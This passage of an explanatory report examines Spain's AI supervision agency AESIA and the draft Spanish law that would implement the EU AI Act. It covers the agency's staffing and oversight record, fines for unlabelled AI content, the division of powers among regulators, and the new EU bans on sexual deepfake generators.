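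Critics also objected to the planned staff, all civil servants with technical, legal or administrative backgrounds. Judith Membrives, a digital rights activist, asked how such a team could observe the social effects of AI. David Cabo, of the transparency group Civio, was more worried about outsourcing. The consultancy Deloitte and the association OdiseIA had drafted the first guides for companies, and under a public tender, a contractor was to define the agency's internal processes and the kinds of professionals it needed. Cabo argued that an agency learns to supervise others by doing this work itself, and that when the work is outsourced, the contractor keeps the knowledge.

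Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser to Artigas, defended the focus on companies. He said lawmakers normally write a law and then look at its consequences, whereas the sandbox would show where discrimination could occur while there was still time to reduce it. He did not rule out bringing in outside staff or collaborators, but said this would be difficult to justify in a public body. Artigas wanted to automate as much of the monitoring as possible, with a tool for checking code and data. Amparo Alonso Betanzos, an AI researcher on the government's advisory board, doubted that this would work for everything, because software can check which data a system collects, but it's harder to automate checks on how people interact with it.

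The statute addresses a few of these complaints. AESIA can hire contract staff, although only civil servants may exercise public authority, and the governing council can set up working groups of independent experts. One department has to create ways of "listening" to associations and foundations that defend people against bias and violations of their rights. But these groups have no vote of their own on the council, whose only seat for an outsider goes to an AI expert proposed by two official advisory bodies and appointed by the minister.

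The agency's later work has done little to change this. By August 2025 it had opened a mailbox for questions from the public and was recruiting people from several disciplines. The mailbox had received more than 500 queries by December. Answering questions is useful, but it doesn't let rights groups help decide what the agency investigates. The criticism about civil society's place in the agency is better supported than the charge of favouring industry, which is only partly fair because AESIA's strongest early power applies to public bodies, and helping small companies follow a complicated law can also protect the public.

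### Supervision so far

AESIA reported in August 2025 that it was already monitoring the Spanish market for AI systems that might be banned. It did not name any systems or give a number of cases. Its first-year figures covered outreach, with more than 100 events and over 12,000 "impacts", a term it did not define. No published decision by AESIA against a company or public body has turned up since then.

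The AEPD has a more visible record. In September 2026 it formally warned a company that was considering an AI tool for screening CVs, according to *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (AEPD, 2026). In October it warned two town councils about plans for video surveillance with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair to AESIA, since data protection law has been in force for years and the EU has postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. But the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and it's not clear what AESIA's monitoring of them has produced.

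In a September 2026 interview with Europa Press, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada* (2026), Gago denied that AI was "desbocada", or running wild, but wanted more transparency and responsibility. He said anyone deploying AI should consider its purpose, safety and sustainability. Asked about warnings from AI developers, he replied that a human always decides whether to deploy a system, and that human oversight should come before deployment. He added that providers must accept the consequences if their systems fail to respect people's health or fundamental rights, according to La Región's *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada* (2026).

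His reply addresses only part of the worry, because a person may approve a system and still be unable to predict or control what it does afterwards. This is why the AI Act's human oversight rule also covers high-risk systems in use.

The best evidence of AESIA's international role also comes from that month, when officials from Poland and Lithuania visited A Coruña to learn how Spain was applying the AI Act. AESIA advised them on technical knowledge, regulatory approaches and practical experience. The visits were part of a project that the European Commission supports and selected from more than 300 applications by member states, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026). They give some support to the ministry's claim in early 2025 that other countries were already looking to AESIA as a model. However, the project is titled *Improving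 the implementation of the AI Act in Poland, Lithuania and Spain*, so it is meant to help Spain too.

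## What would Spain's AI law change, and what are the fines for unlabelled content?

The AI Act already binds companies in Spain because EU regulations apply directly in every member state. Spain's draft AI law would add few duties for them. It would mainly set which authorities enforce the Act, how they handle cases and how much they can fine. Under the bill that the government sent to parliament in May 2026, the maximum fine for unlabelled AI content is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. In March 2025 the press reported fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for such content, but those figures apply to banned AI systems.

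### Why an EU regulation needs a Spanish law

The Act requires each country to name its supervisors and write its own rules on penalties, within EU ceilings. Spain needs an act of parliament to do this because, according to the preamble of the bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026), only a law can define offences, grade penalties and give an authority the power to punish. A government decree, such as the one containing AESIA's statute, is not enough.

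The bill is an organic law, a type that the constitution reserves for matters such as fundamental rights and elections, though only its rules on police misuse of biometric identification and its change to the electoral law have that status. Those parts need an absolute majority in Congress, the lower house, which means 176 of its 350 members.

### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 bill

The government approved a preliminary draft of the law on 11 March 2025 and opened it to public comment. On 26 May 2026 it approved the revised text and sent it to Congress (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). Congress gave the bill to its economy committee on 8 June and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. An August dossier from Congress's documentation service, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), still listed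 the bill as assigned to that committee. No later stage is confirmed, so it is unclear how far the bill had got by December 2026.

The earlier text, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, contained a procedure for judges to authorise live facial recognition by police within 48 hours. The 2026 bill drops that procedure, changes the size of the fines and adds a chapter on AI in central government.

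The 2025 draft also announced a new "digital right" to have an AI system disconnected or withdrawn after a serious incident, such as a death. In such cases, the draft would have required the authority to order the withdrawal along with the fine. The 2026 bill would instead allow the authority to order withdrawal, but only if it explains why the system poses an unacceptable or serious risk.

Some law firms' summaries of the 2026 bill include details from the older draft. Linklaters describes an anonymous reporting channel and a maximum fine of 1% of turnover for minor offences. The published bill protects whistleblowers but has no anonymous reporting channel, and its maximum fine for minor offences is 0.5% of turnover, as DLA Piper reports.

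### What must be labelled, and by whom?

The labelling duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, and the bill only adds penalties for breaching it. Article 50 sets different duties for companies that make AI generators and organisations that use them.

The provider, which makes the AI system, must ensure that it marks its images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. The deployer, which uses the system, must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. If an advertising agency imitates an actor with a voice-cloning tool, for example, the tool's maker has to build in the mark and the agency has to tell the audience that the voice is artificial. This notice must be clear and reach people by the time they first see or hear the content.

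Deployers must also disclose that a text is AI-written if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper normally doesn't have to label AI-assisted articles that it edits.

Providers also don't have to mark the results of routine editing or of changes that don't substantially alter the original. If a deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Legally authorised uses in criminal investigations are exempt. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons does not count as a deployer, so the disclosure duty does not apply to them, though other laws may.

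The labelling duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and most image generators are not high-risk. However, Reuters' *Spain to impose massive fines for not labelling AI-generated content* reports that the digital minister, Óscar López, described the transparency rules as applying to high-risk systems.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission originally proposed giving the makers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. It proposed no delay for disclosing deepfakes. Parliament and the governments agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, and their date may differ from the Commission's.

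Both versions of the Spanish law treat a missing mark and a missing disclosure as serious offences, the middle of three categories. The 2026 bill appears to contain a drafting error. It describes the provider's duty to mark content, which is in paragraph 2 of Article 50, but cites paragraph 1, which is about chatbots. The 2025 draft cited the right paragraph. Congress should make this easy correction, because a company could use the mistake to contest a fine.

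### Where the €35 million figure comes from

Spain's 2025 draft AI law would make incorrect labelling a serious offence, punishable by fines of €500,001 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% of turnover. Euronews's *Spain could fine AI companies up to €35 million* (2025) also called it a serious offence, but gave the fines as €7.5 million to €35 million, or 2% to 7% of global turnover. The draft reserved that range for very serious offences involving banned AI systems. The error looks like a mix-up between categories, because the article gave almost exactly the lower range for another offence, using biometrics to monitor employees' attendance without human supervision.

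Under the 2025 draft, a company's committing the same kind of serious offence twice within two years would have counted as a very serious offence. But the draft set fines for very serious offences only where the system was banned or high-risk, so it was unclear what a repeat offender with an ordinary image generator would pay. The 2026 bill drops the repeat-offence rule and makes repetition one of the factors in setting the fine.

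EU law also rules out the reported maximum. Article 99 of the AI Act limits fines for breaches of Article 50 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% only for banned practices.

The 2026 bill sets a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for serious offences. *Draft Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Management Solutions, also lists transparency failures as serious offences. The bill sets no minimum fines.

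| Offence | 2025 draft | 2026 bill | Maximum under the 2026 bill for a company with €1 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned AI system | €7.5 million to €35 million, or 2% to 7% | Up to €35 million or 7% | €70 million |
| Not reporting a serious incident with a high-risk system | €7.5 million to €15 million, or 2% to 3% | Up to €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| Not marking AI content or disclosing a deepfake | €500,001 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million |
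| Giving an authority inaccurate information | €6,000 to €500,000, or 0.5% to 1% | Up to €500,000 or 0.5% | €5 million |

### What would a company actually pay?

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion runs an advertisement with an undisclosed deepfake. At the 7% that the press reported, it would risk a fine of €70 million. The EU ceiling of 3% comes to €30 million. Under the 2025 draft, the fine would have been between €10 million and €20 million, and under the 2026 bill it would be at most €10 million.

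The company could then halve its fine, to at most €5 million. The bill cuts the fine by 25% if the company admits responsibility and by another 25% if it pays before the final decision. In return, the company gives up its administrative appeals, and if it later challenges the fine in court, it has to pay back the discount.

Most fines would probably be lower than the maximum, because the authority must consider the harm, the number of people affected, and the company's size, intent and cooperation. The authority has 18 months to decide a serious case after opening proceedings.

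For this company, Spain's maximum fine for missing labels is a third of the EU maximum. The government presents its limits as consistent with Article 99, which sets upper limits and leaves the detailed rules to member states. One could object that the EU meant authorities to be able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% in the worst cases, and that Spain's lower maximum prevents this.

Small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, can have their maximum fine set at the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €100,000 for a missing label, or €50,000 after both discounts.

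The fine therefore depends heavily on the size limit. A firm with a turnover of €50 million that counts as medium-sized would risk a fine of €500,000, while one with €60 million that is just too big to qualify would risk €7.5 million. This kind of jump comes from the AI Act, but the authorities will need to use their discretion to avoid absurd results.

Under the 2025 draft, the authority could close a case against a small firm without a fine if the firm fixed the problem and paid for any damage, unless the offence was very serious. The 2026 bill offers a similar option to companies of every size, but only for minor offences. A small firm that forgets a label could therefore no longer avoid a fine this way.

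### Who would supervise what?

AESIA would enforce the labelling rules and supervise any AI system that the bill does not assign to another authority. If a regulator of products such as toys or medical devices told AESIA that it lacked the staff or money to supervise AI, AESIA would take over until that regulator was ready. The bill divides most of the remaining work as follows.

| Authority | Banned uses | Other uses |
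|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school | Labelling, hiring, education, critical infrastructure, most essential services |
| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Facial scraping, sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data | Most non-police biometric identification, migration and border control |
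| General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges | Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, unlawful live facial recognition by police | Policing and the courts |
| Bank of Spain | None | Credit scoring by the financial institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | None | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate General for Insurance and Pension Funds | None | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

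A bank would answer to AESIA for software that ranks job applicants and to the Bank of Spain for software that scores borrowers. Members of the public could send any complaint to AESIA, which would have ten working days to pass it on to the responsible regulator. Filing a complaint would not make them a party to the case.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Spain makes progress on AI regulation* (2026) calls the system ambitious but complex, and warns that powers may overlap. The bill seeks to address this through a joint committee chaired by AESIA. But the committee could not bind the judges' council or independent authorities, so it would depend on their cooperation in the most sensitive fields.

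The first draft gave the AEPD supervision of police AI, including live facial recognition, but the 2026 bill moves those powers to the judges' council. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried Spain's highest data protection authority, which warned that society "must be vigilant". The transfer of those powers may be one reason for the concern, but this is unconfirmed. In the preamble, the government justifies the division of powers by each authority's expertise and by the special independence that the AI Act requires of supervisors in policing, border control and justice.

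AESIA does not yet have that kind of independence, because it belongs to the digital ministry. The bill would give the government six months after the law takes effect to propose new rules for the agency. Those rules would have to protect AESIA from outside instructions, give its leaders a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissing them. Only then would AESIA take charge of AI systems meant to influence voters, which the 2025 draft assigned to the Central Electoral Board. The reform would remove the main weakness in AESIA's current statute, but it depends on further legislation.

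### Has AESIA been able to fine since August 2025?

Spain's first draft law would have allowed fines for banned AI systems from 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. That draft did not become law, and its successor was still in Congress a year later. El Plural nonetheless reported in September 2026 that AESIA had been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025.

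The better reading is that AESIA had no power to fine under the AI Act in August 2025 and could not gain it until parliament passed the bill. Supporters of El Plural's version could argue that the Act applies directly and sets the maximum fines, but it leaves the penalty rules and the choice of authority to each country, and the Spanish government holds that both require a law. Spain's constitution also forbids retroactive penalties, so AESIA could not use the new law to punish earlier conduct.

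Companies still have to obey the Act in the meantime. A company that breaks one of its bans may also be breaking data protection, consumer or criminal law. The AEPD, for example, can already fine a private company that misuses personal data in an AI system. But if a company only leaves a label off an AI-made video and breaks no other law, Spain has no penalty for it until the bill takes effect.

### Public bodies would get warnings, not fines

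The AI Act lets each country decide whether to fine its public authorities, and Spain has chosen not to. If a ministry or town council broke the rules, the supervisor would declare the breach, issue a warning and order corrections. The employees involved could face disciplinary action.

There is a reasonable case for not fining public bodies, since a fine would mostly move taxpayers' money from one account to another. But deterrence then depends largely on warnings, and the 2026 bill makes them weaker. Under the 2025 draft, the authority would have reprimanded senior officials by job title in the official gazette if they had ignored technical reports or earlier demands. The new version lets it mention the ignored reports and order stronger corrections, but not single out anyone.

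The bill would also require central government to keep an inventory of the AI systems used in its administrative procedures, and each state body to appoint an AI officer. DLA Piper says the inventory would cover all such systems, not only high-risk ones. But there are broad exceptions, including defence, national security, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and many fraud detection systems, and a change to tax law would keep the tax agency's anti-fraud algorithms secret. Regional governments and town councils would not have to take part. An entry would have to give little more than the system's category and the organisations behind it, so a citizen could learn that an algorithm existed but not necessarily how it affected a decision.

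### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Labels do not solve the problem of sexual deepfakes, because the victim suffers even if everyone knows the image is fake. The ban Spain proposed after the Grok scandal is therefore separate from the labelling duty and applies to the AI systems themselves.

The agreement of 7 May 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus, adds two bans to the AI Act's original eight. According to La Moncloa, one covers systems that can create or alter realistic images, video or audio of a person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that can produce child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell such systems in the EU, and nobody may put them into service or use them there. France supported the Spanish proposal. A separate Spanish bill on the protection of minors, which was before Congress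 in May 2026, would change the criminal code to punish sexual deepfakes.

Spain had mixed success in the rest of the Omnibus negotiations. MEPs wanted to move the AI rules for products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery into the laws for each product. Spain opposed this as deregulation, and only the rules for machinery were moved, with safeguards. Spain also helped to keep a simplified register for systems that operate in a high-risk field but are exempt from the high-risk duties because they pose no direct threat to safety, health or rights.

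The Omnibus's delay to the high-risk duties should not require changes to the Spanish bill. The 2025 draft copied the old EU dates into its penalty rules, but the 2026 bill contains no such dates, and a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply.

The government approved the bill 19 days after the EU agreement, but the bill's list of very serious offences includes only the original eight bans, not the two new ones. AESIA would automatically supervise the new bans until ministers chose another authority. But by the government's own reasoning, only a law can create an offence, so Congress would have to add the new bans to the list before any Spanish authority could use the bill to fine the maker of a sexual deepfake generator.
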